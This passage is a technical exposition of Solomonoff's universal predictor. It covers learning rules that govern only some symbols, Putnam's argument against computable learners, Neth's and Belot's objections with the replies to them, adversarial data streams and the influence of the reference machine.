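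If the sequence is not random for one of these hypotheses, its deficiency with respect to that hypothesis tends to infinity, and the source eventually outperforms the hypothesis. The other hypotheses are measures for which the sequence is random, as it is for μ. A theorem Vladimir Vovk published in 1987 shows that if a sequence is random for two computable measures, their forecasts on it converge to each other. The predictor's forecasts therefore converge to the source's on every random sequence.

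Milovanov proves that the total squared error on each such sequence is finite, and that its average is at most K(μ) × 2^(1.5K(μ)), up to a constant factor. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, this bound is about 10^47, compared with 69 for M. He knows of no sequence on which the best explanation switches among exponentially many hypotheses, so a much better bound may be possible.

Under log loss, however, the predictor is far more vulnerable to a misleading opening. After a thousand heads, its best explanation on any natural reference machine is "all heads", which assigns probability zero to tails. If the next flip is tails, the predictor's loss on it is infinite, while M's loss is only about 20 bits plus a constant.

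## Streams in which only some symbols follow a rule

In a stream such as 00 11 00 00 11, every second bit repeats the one before it. Anything may choose the other bits, including a deceiver who consults M before each one and never stops. The stream therefore need not have a computable source, and Solomonoff's theorem does not apply. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon notice the repetition. A universal predictor ought to learn it too.

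### What the extra-loss bound leaves open

The cap on M's extra loss over any computable predictor holds on this stream, as on every other. Hutter shows that such a cap can be useful even when the source is not computable, as with a coin whose bias no algorithm can compute. Over n flips, Laplace's rule loses on average only about ½ log2 n bits more than a forecaster who knows the bias, and M loses at most a constant more than Laplace's rule. Over a million flips, M's expected extra loss relative to that forecaster is therefore at most about ten bits plus a constant, so its average error per flip is tiny. More generally, M's average error per symbol tends to zero whenever some computable predictor's average extra loss per symbol, relative to the source, tends to zero.

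This isn't enough for the repeated bits. The obvious computable predictor to compare with M gives each free bit probability 1/2 and each repeated bit probability 1, so it loses one bit per pair. M's total loss exceeds this by at most a constant. But M could satisfy that bound by forever giving every free bit that occurs probability 0.6 and every repeated bit probability 5/6, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 1/2. Its gains on the free bits would offset a lasting bias on the repeated ones. Sterkenburg points out more generally that a mixture need not converge on every sequence where one of its members does, even though its total loss is never much higher than that member's.

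A better rival would copy M's forecasts on the free bits and predict the repeated bits with certainty. The losses on the free bits would cancel, and M's total loss on the repeated bits would be at most the rival's complexity. But M's mixture may not contain this rival. An algorithm's estimates of M's forecasts can fall as well as rise, so the rival need not be lower-semicomputable.

### Why the normalised predictor learns the rule

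Lattimore and colleagues consider a rule that is an algorithm which reads the symbols so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. They showed that if the rule predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does, M's normalised forecasts for the symbols the rule predicts tend to 1, whatever the other symbols are.

The proof looks at strings that obey the rule until their last symbol and then break it. No such string is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1, and an algorithm can recognise them. The coding argument for a run of zeros that ends in a 1 therefore works here too. If x is the stream so far, b the symbol that the rule predicts and b′ the other symbol, M gives xb′ a probability of at most 2^(−K(xb′)), up to a constant factor. Since K(xb′) and K(xb) differ by at most a constant, the normalised forecast for the wrong symbol is at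 most

c × 2^(−K(xb)) / M(xb).

The numerator is roughly the probability that a random program prints xb and halts, while M(xb) is the probability that its output begins with xb. Along a string of zeros, for example, M stays above a positive constant while 2^(−K) shrinks. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that the ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence, which completes the argument. They never published the proof, but Andreev and Kumok report in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014) that Miller gave them a copy.

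The rule must give an answer, even if only to abstain, after every beginning of the actual stream. This allows some surprisingly hard rules. Suppose the stream lists programs that each halt with some output, and follows each program with the first bit of its output. Running the program yields the bit, so M learns to predict it. The requirement excludes rules that abstain by running forever. For example, if the stream records which programs halt, an algorithm can predict every 1 by running the corresponding program, but it never finishes on the 0s. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules but leave the question open.

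### Why normalisation matters

The theorem is false without normalisation, even for repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues construct strings after which M assigns almost all its probability to programs that print nothing more.

Given a number n, an algorithm starts with the empty string z and approximates M from below. Whenever its estimate of M for z followed by some symbol exceeds 2^(−n), it appends the opposite symbol to z. Each step excludes continuations of z with total probability at least 2^(−n) under M, so the process stops after at most 2^n steps. At that point M(z0) and M(z1) are each at most 2^(−n). But M(z) is at least 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program that contains n can print z as it grows. For n = 100, the probability under M that any symbol follows z is therefore below 2^(−85), up to a constant factor.

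Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, with n growing fast enough to outweigh everything before it, and then write every symbol twice. Some programs print the doubled string but stall halfway through a pair. On the resulting stream, M's unnormalised forecast for the repeated bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often. The right symbol is still the more likely of the two in the long run, because the missing probability does not go to the wrong symbol. For the same reason, dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) removes the shortfall.

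Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the unnormalised failure occurs for some universal semimeasures but not others, though they do not prove it. Their forecasts are all normalised, as are the forecasts from M discussed below.

### How fast the errors shrink

M's error on a symbol is the probability it gives to the wrong symbol. On a computable sequence, the errors add up to at most about K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the sequence. Lattimore and colleagues hoped for a similar bound on selected bits, with the complexity of the rule in place of K, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound exists.

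Their counterexample can use a rule as simple as "every second bit is 0". Let x now be the free bits seen so far. M's error on the next 0 is at least a constant times 2^(−K(x))/M(x), because a short program can turn x into the full string and back. Andreev and Kumok proved that this ratio, though it tends to zero, has an infinite sum along some sequences. This can happen even when the free bits record which numbers belong to a set whose members an algorithm can list.

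The sum grows extremely slowly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, for infinitely many lengths N, some string of N bits brings it to at least a constant times

log N / (log log N)².

With logarithms to base 2, this expression is about 1 for a million bits and still below 5 for 10^100 bits. They also show that the sum never grows faster than (log N)² (log log N)² times a factor that depends on the rule.

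An infinite sum of errors on the rule-governed bits makes the log loss on those bits infinite too, since the loss on each is at least 1.44 times the error. M's total loss still stays within the cap, so M must offset this loss on the free bits. Its total loss there eventually falls below that of any computable forecaster of the free bits by more than any fixed amount. M therefore does trade higher loss on the governed bits for lower loss on the free bits, which the extra-loss bound could not rule out, but its errors on the governed bits shrink to zero.

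The sum of the squared errors, by contrast, is always finite. If an algorithm of k bits can decide which strings obey the rule, the sum is at most k⁴ × 2^(2k), up to a constant factor. Because the sum is finite, the errors tend to zero, and this argument does not rely on the unpublished proof of 2010. The bound is numerically very weak. For a 100-bit rule, the expression is about 10^68, compared with 69 for a computable source of the same complexity. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds.

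The exponential also weakens the guarantee for streams with misleading openings. Suppose the stream breaks the rule for its first l symbols and obeys it from then on. "Abstain for l symbols, then apply the rule" is itself a rule, and its complexity exceeds the original rule's by at most K(l) plus a constant. If the source is computable, a million misleading symbols add about 40 bits to the bound on M's loss. When only some symbols follow a rule, the same 40 bits multiply the bound on the squared errors by 2^80, or about 10^24. M still learns the rule. The theorem doesn't rule out that misleading symbols make it take far longer, but nobody has shown that this ever happens.

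### A game of weights and flow

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok introduced. Alice and Bob play on the infinite tree of binary strings. Alice places weights on strings, with a total of at most 1. Bob starts with one unit of flow at the root and sends it down the tree, where the flow out of a string can't exceed the flow into it. Neither player may later reduce a weight or a flow. Alice wins if, along some branch, the ratios of weight to flow add up to more than an agreed target. A second version of the game uses the sum of the squared ratios instead.

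A computable winning strategy for either player gives a theorem about M. For an upper bound, let Alice's weight on each string be the probability M assigns to breaking the rule there, which an algorithm can approximate from below. Bob's replies then define a lower-semicomputable semimeasure, which M dominates. For a lower bound, let Bob's flow be M. An algorithm can then approximate Alice's weights from below, and 2^(−K(x)) is at least her weight on x, up to a constant factor.

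Alice has an advantage because she can wait to place some of her weights. If she had to place them all at once, Bob could divide the flow at each string in proportion to the weights below it, and no branch would exceed a sum of 1. In Andreev and Kumok's smallest example, she starts by placing a weight of 1/4 on the string 0 and another 1/4 on 00.

- If Bob sends less than 1/2 to 00 and no more than 1/2 to 0, the two ratios already add up to more than 1.
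- If he sends more than 1/2 to 0, Alice puts her remaining 1/2 on the string 1. Bob has less than 1/2 left to send there, so that ratio alone exceeds 1.
- If he sends exactly 1/2 to 0 and all of it on to 00, she puts her remaining 1/2 on 01. Bob can send at most 1/2 there, so the ratio at 01 is at least 1, and the ratio at 0 adds at least 1/4.

Alice can reach any target by repeating such manoeuvres further down the tree. Each one adds less as the sum grows. Bauwens and Kuznetsov calculate that a sum of s requires strings whose length is exponential in s, so the total error grows only about as fast as log N.

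Bob can win the version with squares. For each whole number i, he keeps the number of strings on any branch with a ratio above 2^(−i) below i(i + 1)2^i. Whenever Alice raises the count to this limit, he sends just enough flow down the branch to bring one of the ratios back to 2^(−i). Each unit of this flow uses up i(i + 1) units of Alice's weight, so he needs at most 1/(i(i + 1)) for each i, which adds up to at most 1 over all i. Strings with ratios between 2^(−i) and 2^(1−i) then contribute at most 4i(i + 1)/2^i to the sum of squares, and these bounds sum to 32. A small adjustment handles the few ratios above 1. Without squaring, the bounds would be 2i(i + 1), and their sum would diverge.

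The exponential factor appears when Bob's flow becomes a hypothesis in M's mixture. Bob's strategy depends on the rule, so his flow may have a weight of only about 2^(−K), where K is the rule's complexity. Each of M's errors can then be 2^K times the ratio in the game. In Solomonoff's theorem, the same weight contributes only K bits to the error bound, because the bound includes the logarithm of the weight once for the whole sequence.

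### Colour films and black-and-white films

In online classification, a learner predicts the label of each input and then sees the correct label. When the inputs and labels are written as one stream, only the labels have to follow a rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of distinguishing black-and-white films from colour films in video files. The rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic probability measure over films might be very complex, and it is unclear what such a measure would be.

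Solomonoff's theorem treats the films and the labels as the output of one source. If the films take a billion bits to describe, the bound on the total squared error is about 700 million, however simple the labels are. Most of that bound presumably covers errors on the films, but the theorem gives no separate bound for errors on the labels.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a bound for labels that does not depend on the inputs. If a program of k bits computes the label within some fixed computable time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most k³ (log k)⁴, up to a constant factor that depends on the time limit. For k = 100, k³ (log k)⁴ is about two billion, which is vastly smaller than 10^68 but larger than the 700 million from Solomonoff's theorem. The new bound, however, stays the same even if the films take a trillion bits to describe or follow no computable law.

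The improvement comes from letting Bob play against all short classifiers at once, so that describing his strategy requires only the number k, not the rule. The time limit makes this possible, because an algorithm can list all programs shorter than k bits, of which there are fewer than 2^k, and stop those that run too long. Bob sorts them as in the halving algorithm, a standard method of online learning. At each label he follows the majority prediction of the remaining classifiers and moves those that predicted otherwise to another group. Each time the true classifier is moved, the number of classifiers still with it at least halves, so it passes through at most k groups. Bob divides his flow among k strategies, one for each group. The method requires every classifier to treat the same symbols as labels, but general rules may govern different symbols.

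The theorem requires every label to be correct, so it does not cover streams that begin with mislabelled examples. Even if every label is 0, the sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit.

A predictor designed for classification avoids the unlimited sum. It takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, so gains on the inputs cannot offset errors on the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that its unsquared errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant on every sequence of inputs, which is about 69 plus a constant for a 100-bit classifier. This predictor is therefore a better choice than M when it is known in advance which symbols are labels.

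### Rules that hold only with some probability

A rule may also give probabilities, such as "every second bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9". Lattimore and colleagues left open whether M learns such rules when the other bits are arbitrary, and the question is still open. Kusum (2026) answers the same question for a different universal predictor in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*.

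The hypotheses in this version are randomised machines that may consult a reflective oracle. The oracle answers whether the output probabilities of machines that use the same oracle exceed a given threshold, and it may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold. Allowing random answers prevents the contradiction that would arise if a machine queried the oracle about its own output and then did the opposite. The universal predictor for this class belongs to the class, and a machine with the oracle can calculate its forecasts to any accuracy. The class therefore also contains the rival that copies the predictor on the free bits and follows the rule elsewhere, so the simple argument that failed for M works here.

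Kusum states the result for rules that give lower and upper limits on the probability of a 1. The limits coincide when the rule gives a precise probability, and they are 0 and 1 for a free bit. The error at each step is the squared distance from the forecast to the permitted range. For any source that respects the limits, computable or not, the expected sum of these errors is at most half of (K + C) ln 2, where K is the complexity of the rule and C is a constant. For a 100-bit rule, this is about 35 plus a constant. If the rule takes effect only after a million misleading symbols, the bound rises by about 14, whereas the bound for M on an exact rule grows by a factor of 10^24.

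This predictor also has a guarantee that holds for every sequence, whether or not the sequence has a source or follows a rule. If it keeps giving a 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of 1s on those occasions ends up within that range or arbitrarily close to it, provided that forecasts near the edges of the range count for less. Kusum notes that some reflective oracles can be computed as limits of successive guesses. With such an oracle, the predictor's forecasts are no more uncomputable than M's.

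## Sequences built to defeat a computable predictor

No algorithm computes M's forecasts, so any runnable learner must be weaker than M, but it can keep part of M's protection. For example, if a runnable mixture gives a restart hypothesis a weight of 2^(−20), its total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's by more than 20 bits, whatever the data.

But no computable mixture can include every computable predictor, because Putnam showed in 1963 that for every forecasting algorithm there is a computable sequence that the algorithm never learns to predict.

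### Putnam's argument, run against Laplace's rule

Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal formal method of induction. Such a method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, but Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions. The table shows the first five steps of his construction, in Sterkenburg's short form, applied to Laplace's rule. At each step, we add a symbol to which the rule has just given a probability of at most one half, choosing 0 if the forecasts tie.

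| Step | Seen so far | Forecast for 0 | Forecast for 1 | Symbol written | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |

Laplace's rule loses 5.91 bits on the first five symbols of the sequence, which alternates forever. The rule only counts symbols, so it cannot detect the alternation. After a thousand symbols it has lost about 1,005 bits, and its forecasts are still close to one half. M's total loss on the same sequence never exceeds a constant, because the alternating pattern has a short description.

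Even a more sophisticated algorithm loses at least one bit per symbol on the sequence built to defeat it, so it gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 2^(−n) and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. (The loss per symbol can be slightly below one bit if the algorithm can only approximate its forecasts.) A program for the sequence needs only the predictor's program and some fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's program takes a million bits, M's total loss on the sequence is at most a million bits plus a constant. The predictor loses about that much in the first million symbols and continues to lose at the same rate.

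Suppose a learner gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the sequence that defeats it, 0101 and so on. The learner then loses at most one bit on that sequence. But the new mixture is also an algorithm, so Putnam's construction produces a sequence that defeats it too, which begins with 10 and then repeats 01 forever.

Putnam's construction also defeats a fixed algorithm that keeps adding hypotheses as data arrive, because the whole procedure is still one algorithm. The construction no longer applies if people propose new hypotheses without following a fixed rule, but then convergence needs a new proof. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn formalised a Bayesian learner that can take in new hypotheses as it learns. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that this learner loses the usual guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, and offers another version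 that keeps a form of that guarantee.

### How M escapes, and what the escape costs

The mixture of all computable measures learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it is not computable and lies outside the class it mixes. M does belong to the class it mixes, because Levin enlarged the class.

Sterkenburg explains the move by comparing it with functions on whole numbers. If an algorithm could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that always return an answer, then g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would be one of them, yet it would differ from every function on the list, so no such algorithm exists. But an algorithm can list all programs, including those that sometimes run for ever. This causes no contradiction, because g(i) has no value when fᵢ(i) has none. Semimeasures are the counterpart of these programs for probabilities, which is why M can belong to the class that it mixes.

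M's forecasts, unlike M(x) itself, are not lower-semicomputable. If an algorithm could approximate them all from below, we could search for a number of 1s after which the algorithm confirms that M gives another 1 a probability above one half, write that many 1s and then a 0, and repeat. The search would always succeed, since M learns any sequence that ends in endless 1s. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give the wrong symbol more than half the probability infinitely often, which contradicts M's convergence. Sterkenburg credits Jan Leike and Hutter with the first proof.

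M's forecasts are therefore only limit-computable, which means an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that tends to the right value, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who wants to use M has to stop guessing at some point and issue a forecast. If an algorithm decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no algorithm can make that decision, M isn't within practical reach after all. Sterkenburg adds that enlarging the class again, to all limit-computable predictors, doesn't avoid the problem, because the same argument works with an oracle for the halting problem.

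### Neth's dilemma

M depends on the choice of reference machine and is incomputable. Defenders of Solomonoff's theory have an answer to each objection, but Neth argues that the two answers are incompatible.

They reply to the complaint about the machine that the effect of the choice disappears as data accumulate. On data from a computable source, the forecasts of any two universal predictors converge to the source's, and so to each other. Neth derives a broader agreement from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two probability measures agree on which events have probability zero, then with probability one the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to zero as both are updated on the same data. Neth takes universal predictors to meet this condition because each dominates the other.

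The defenders reply to the complaint about incomputability that we can approximate M, for example by cutting off the search for short programs after a fixed time. But each computable approximation assigns probability zero to its own Putnam sequence, and another approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. If so, the two don't assign probability zero to the same events, and the theorem no longer applies.

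Two computable learners can end up far apart after seeing the same data. One learner treats every symbol as a fair coin flip, while the other gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to "all zeros". After twenty zeros, the first still gives another 0 a probability of one half, while the second gives it 0.9999995. They differ even more on the hypothesis that only zeros will follow. The first always gives it probability zero, while the second already gives it a probability within one in a million of 1. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one measure gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

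One could admit only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. Each would then assign probability zero to the Putnam sequences of all of them. They would therefore share substantive assumptions about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary. A defender who insists on universality must accept a predictor that nobody can run, and one who settles for a usable approximation must accept that the choice of machine and cut-off may matter forever.

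Neth considers the objection that the approximations are only calculating tools and that the reasoner's real prior is still M. He doubts that a physical agent could have an incomputable prior in any meaningful sense, since it can presumably represent and act on only a computable one. Whether he is right depends on what it takes to have a prior, which he leaves open. The objection changes little for prediction, because the forecasts come from the approximation, which has a Putnam sequence.

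If both computable mixtures give the source positive weight, they converge to it with probability one, so they eventually agree. Lasting disagreement therefore requires a source that at least one of them leaves out, which narrows the dilemma. Neth also grants that the result should not trouble subjective Bayesians, who already accept that a prior contains personal assumptions. The result counts against the claim that M provides a usable prior without such assumptions.

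### M as an ideal to approximate

Solomonoff called algorithmic probability "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, M is an ideal that real methods should approach as computing power grows. It is similar to the norms of rationality that philosophers study, which no person could fully satisfy.

Sterkenburg (2026) concludes that the ideal gives very little guidance. For any computable predictor, we can choose a reference machine and a limit on computation so that the predictor is the only program that runs within the limit. Every existing method, including Laplace's rule, is then an approximation to M, so describing a method that way is uninformative. The advice to get closer to M also doesn't help us choose a reference machine or determine which of two approximations will predict better next year. And no computable approximation has the universal convergence that made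 M the ideal.

Sterkenburg raises the same doubt about attempts to explain deep learning through Solomonoff induction. Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions, meaning functions that a standard algorithm can compress well. Sterkenburg regards this as a possibly important finding about one bias, but he thinks calling that bias a stand-in for the universal prior doesn't explain why it suits real data.

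Sterkenburg concludes that what remains of the gold standard is the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which he finds shallow. The advice is better than he allows for a learner that may face misleading early data. Giving half the weight to a new predictor adds at most one bit to the total loss, while leaving out a restart hypothesis can add thousands of bits, as the two models of *Alice* showed. The advice doesn't settle which hypotheses to add when computing time is limited, so Sterkenburg is right that the designer has to choose a bias and defend it.

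### Belot's charge of arrogance

Putnam's argument concerns computable learners. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, raised an objection that also applies to incomputable ones. He charged Bayesians with pride ("orgulity") because they must be certain that they will eventually succeed, even on problems where failure is, in one sense, the normal outcome.

Let R be a countable set of infinite sequences such that every finite string begins some member of R. One example is the set of binary sequences with only finitely many 1s. A Bayesian learner sees a sequence one symbol at a time and updates the probability that it belongs to R. Belot counts the learner as succeeding on a sequence in R if this probability eventually stays at or above one half, and on a sequence outside R if it eventually stays below one half. The learner's failure set consists of the sequences on which it does not succeed.

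Any prior that obeys the standard axioms assigns probability zero to its own failure set. Yet Belot proves that for every prior, every finite string begins some sequence in the failure set, so no finite amount of data rules out failure.

The result is stronger for priors that Belot calls open-minded about R, meaning that after any data, some continuation would raise the probability of R to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. For these priors, the failure set is topologically large. Suppose two players take turns adding a finite string of any length to a growing sequence. A set is topologically large, or residual, if the second player can force the finished sequence into it whatever the first player does. Against an open-minded learner, the second player uses each turn to add a string that raises the probability of R to at least one half and then one that lowers it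 below one half again, so the probability crosses one half infinitely often and the learner never settles on whether R holds.

We can follow the changes for a learner that gives half its weight to a fair coin, under which R has probability zero. It spreads the other half over R by drawing a length n with probability 2^(−n), tossing a coin n times and writing zeros from then on. Its probability for R passes one half when the stream becomes twice as long as the position of its last 1. If the 1s occur at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the learner starts to favour R at symbol 20, and by symbol 99 the odds are more than 2^79 to 1 for R. The 1 at symbol 100 changes the odds to 2^99 to 1 against R, and at symbol 200 the learner favours R again. Both the learner and the sequence that defeats it are computable.

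The theorem also covers normalised M when the members of R are computable. M is open-minded because, after any opening, further data can bring its probability that only zeros will follow, or that the digits of π will, close to 1. But M fails only on incomputable sequences. If the sequence is computable, M gives it a positive prior probability, its posterior probability tends to 1, and M ends up correct about R.

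Belot accepts that every other kind of method also fails on such problems. He objects that a Bayesian must assign probability zero to the failure of their own prior, whereas a reasonable person might adopt a prior and still think it could fail. He does not regard the failures as mere sceptical fantasies, because observation eventually refutes every false hypothesis about the sequence. He also does not think that rationality could forbid open-minded priors. For example, someone recording, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet may reasonably treat no finite record as settling whether the pattern is periodic.

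### Replies to Belot

*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) observes that the replies largely accept open-mindedness and attack Belot's other assumptions. One target is countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) says Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who don't think rationality requires this axiom. Without the axiom, a learner may assign a positive probability to its own failure.

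Other critics took Belot to demand that learners give topologically large sets positive probability. Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object that such conditions would force extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. The demand would be absurd for a fair coin, because half of its flips are heads in the long run with probability one, yet the set of sequences with that property is topologically small. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot needs only the much weaker premise that modesty is sometimes permissible. Their reading fits Belot's text better and makes his objection harder to dismiss.

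Nielsen and Stewart then strengthen Elga's reply. They prove that, without countable additivity, any assignment of probabilities to finite strings can be extended to hypotheses about infinite sequences so that every topologically large set has probability one. If the set of sequences on which a learner fails is large, the learner then assigns probability one to its own failure. Its forecasts of the next symbol stay the same because they depend only on its probabilities for finite strings. A proud learner and a modest one can therefore make identical forecasts forever and incur identical losses after any misleading early data. They differ only on hypotheses that no finite amount of data could settle.

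In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Simon Huttegger argues that most of Belot's worry about such hypotheses goes away if we interpret convergence as a claim about arbitrarily large but finite numbers of observations. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he concedes that some hypotheses may stay beyond the reach of any finite investigation and that standard probability theory cannot express this adequately, and he proposes a nonstandard theory of probability that can.

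Nielsen and Stewart sympathise with those who deny that topological size should guide belief. The game suggests a reason to agree, because its second player knows the learner's prior and intervenes infinitely often. Topological size measures what such an opponent can force, which is a poor guide to what data will look like when nobody is choosing it to mislead the learner. Belot's result therefore gives little reason to expect failure on ordinary data, though it does show that a learner can be certain of success and still be made to fail by an opponent.

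*Pride and Probability* (2024) shows that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which convergence is atypical.

Another of Belot's results covers all Bayesian forecasters. Suppose we sort days by whether the forecast chance of snow was at least one half, then compare the average forecast in each group with how often it snowed. On a topologically large set of sequences, the two fail to match. The construction is essentially Putnam's, since the opponent makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half. The sharp cutoff at one half can matter a great deal. On the sequence 0101..., half of the symbols are 1s, and Laplace's rule always forecasts a 1 with probability one half or slightly less. Yet a 0 follows every forecast of exactly one half and a 1 follows every lower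 forecast, so the rule fails Belot's test as badly as possible.

### Streams that react to the learner

To write a Putnam sequence in advance, someone has to know the learner's algorithm. An adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the next symbol doesn't need to know it, and can contradict the forecasts of even a learner that follows no algorithm.

Suppose the stream produces a 0 unless the learner has just given 0 a probability above 0.99, in which case it produces a 1. A learner that always gives 0 a probability of exactly 0.99 sees only zeros and loses 0.0145 bits on each. Going above 0.99 loses at least 6.6 bits at once, so no forecaster can do better. The best policy therefore has a lasting bias of 0.01, because any higher probability for 0 would make the stream produce a 1.

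The cap on M's extra loss still holds on such a stream, but it is a weaker guarantee than it seems because it compares M with other predictors only on the symbols generated in response to M's forecasts. If another predictor had been in M's place, the stream might have been different and easier to predict.

If the stream reacts one step late and the data include the learner's past forecasts, a program can predict a 1 whenever the learner gave the previous symbol a probability above 1 − 2^(−10,000,000,000) of being 0, and a 0 otherwise. Unlike a program for a Putnam sequence, this program doesn't have to simulate the learner, because it reads the last forecast from the data. It is therefore short and fast, and even a mixture with a strict limit on computing time can include it.

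Suppose the program takes 1,000 bits and the data so far are all zeros. The first time the learner's confidence passes the threshold, the program predicts a 1 for the next step. The program has fitted all the earlier data, so it still has a weight of at least 2^(−1000), and the learner must give the 1 at least that much probability. This is more than 2^(−10,000,000,000), so the learner cannot pass the threshold twice in a row.

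The learner can eventually remain confident that the zeros will continue. If a program predicts a 1 and another 0 follows, that 0 refutes the program. A variant that ignores the first m occasions can take over, but it needs about 2 log2 m more bits. Such variants can keep interrupting the learner's confidence for more than 2^(4,000,000,000) occasions, but each interruption uses up some of a limited supply of prior weight, so there can be only finitely many. If "always zero" has a prior weight of one half, the learner's total loss over the entire sequence of zeros is at most one bit.

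## A reference machine with the bias built in

The choice of reference machine can mislead a learner before any data arrive, because the machine sets the prior weights. A misleading opening has a similar effect, because M's forecasts after an opening are the same as those of a universal predictor that starts with no data on a different reference machine.

### An opening as a new machine

Let x be any opening and ν any hypothesis about the symbols that follow. The restart hypothesis "print x, then follow ν" has a complexity of at most K(x) + K(ν) plus a constant. Since M(x) is at most 1, dominance gives

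M(y|x) ≥ M(xy) ≥ 2^(−K(x) − K(ν) − c) ν(y).

After the opening, M therefore still dominates every hypothesis, including every computable measure. The factor depends on x and ν but not on y.

We can also construct the new machine, V, explicitly. V runs the same programs as the reference machine but deletes x from the start of the output, and prints nothing if the output doesn't begin with x. If we feed V coin flips, its output begins with y with probability M(xy), which is M(y|x) times the fixed number M(x). M(x) cancels when we normalise the forecasts, so a learner that starts with V as its reference machine predicts exactly as M does after x. V is also universal, because any program that makes the reference machine print x and then imitate another machine makes V imitate that machine.

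If x is a thousand heads, the shortest program for the fair coin is longer on V than on the original machine by up to about 20 bits plus a constant, because the program has to make the original machine print the heads first.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that every string's complexity on U differs from its complexity on V by at most c.

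The proof uses an interpreter for V that runs on U and is i bits long. Putting this interpreter in front of any program for V makes a program for U with the same output, so K on U is at most K on V plus i. An interpreter for U that runs on V gives the bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The same interpreter connects the predictors. A random program for U begins with the interpreter for V with probability 2^(−i), so

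M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−i) M_V(x),

where the subscripts name the machines. On any sequence, the learner on U therefore loses at most i bits more than the learner on V. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, this limit is 10,000 bits for the entire infinite sequence. But a learner could lose that much by doing one bit worse than its rival on each of the first 10,000 symbols. Hutter accepts that forecasts for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary.

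Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is reassuring only if we choose the machines before the sequence. For any two fixed machines, the difference between a sequence's two complexities, divided by its length, tends to zero as the sequence grows. But if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

### What a machine can do that an opening cannot

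Suppose V reads the first N bits of its program. If they are all 0s, it runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine U. Otherwise it uses the rest as a source of randomness and prints the flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. V is universal, and its predictor is

M_V(x) = 2^(−N) M_U(x) + (1 − 2^(−N)) ν(x),

where ν is the 90% coin. Now let the source be a fair coin. Each flip reduces the log odds in favour of ν by

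½ log2(0.5/0.9) + ½ log2(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.737 bits

on average. For N = 1,000, the learner's forecast for heads therefore stays near 0.9 for about 1,360 flips, and for N = 1,000,000 it stays there for about 1.36 million. In the long run, the learner loses N bits more than it would have lost on U.

An opening of 1,000 symbols can do much less damage on U, even if a deceiver chooses every symbol. By the bound for arbitrary openings, it adds at most about 20 bits plus a constant to the loss on later fair flips. The expected number of flips on which the normalised forecast for heads is 0.9 or higher is therefore at most about 27, plus 1.4 for each bit in the constant. To add 1,000 bits to the loss, an opening would need at least 2^500 symbols (about 10^150), up to a constant factor.

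The difference comes from how long a program must be to disregard the misleading information. A restart hypothesis can disregard a misleading opening with a short instruction that states where the opening ends. But to disregard a bad machine, a program has to run an interpreter for a better one. That interpreter must itself be written for the bad machine, whose designer can make even the shortest such interpreter as long as they like.

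On any one machine, the effect of the bias still fades, because every computable source has finite complexity there and the convergence theorem applies. But no single bound on the error holds for all machines, because N can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee also covers only passive prediction, where the forecasts don't affect the data. A bad machine can have worse consequences for an agent whose actions determine what it observes.

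### Why Solomonoff wanted a biased machine

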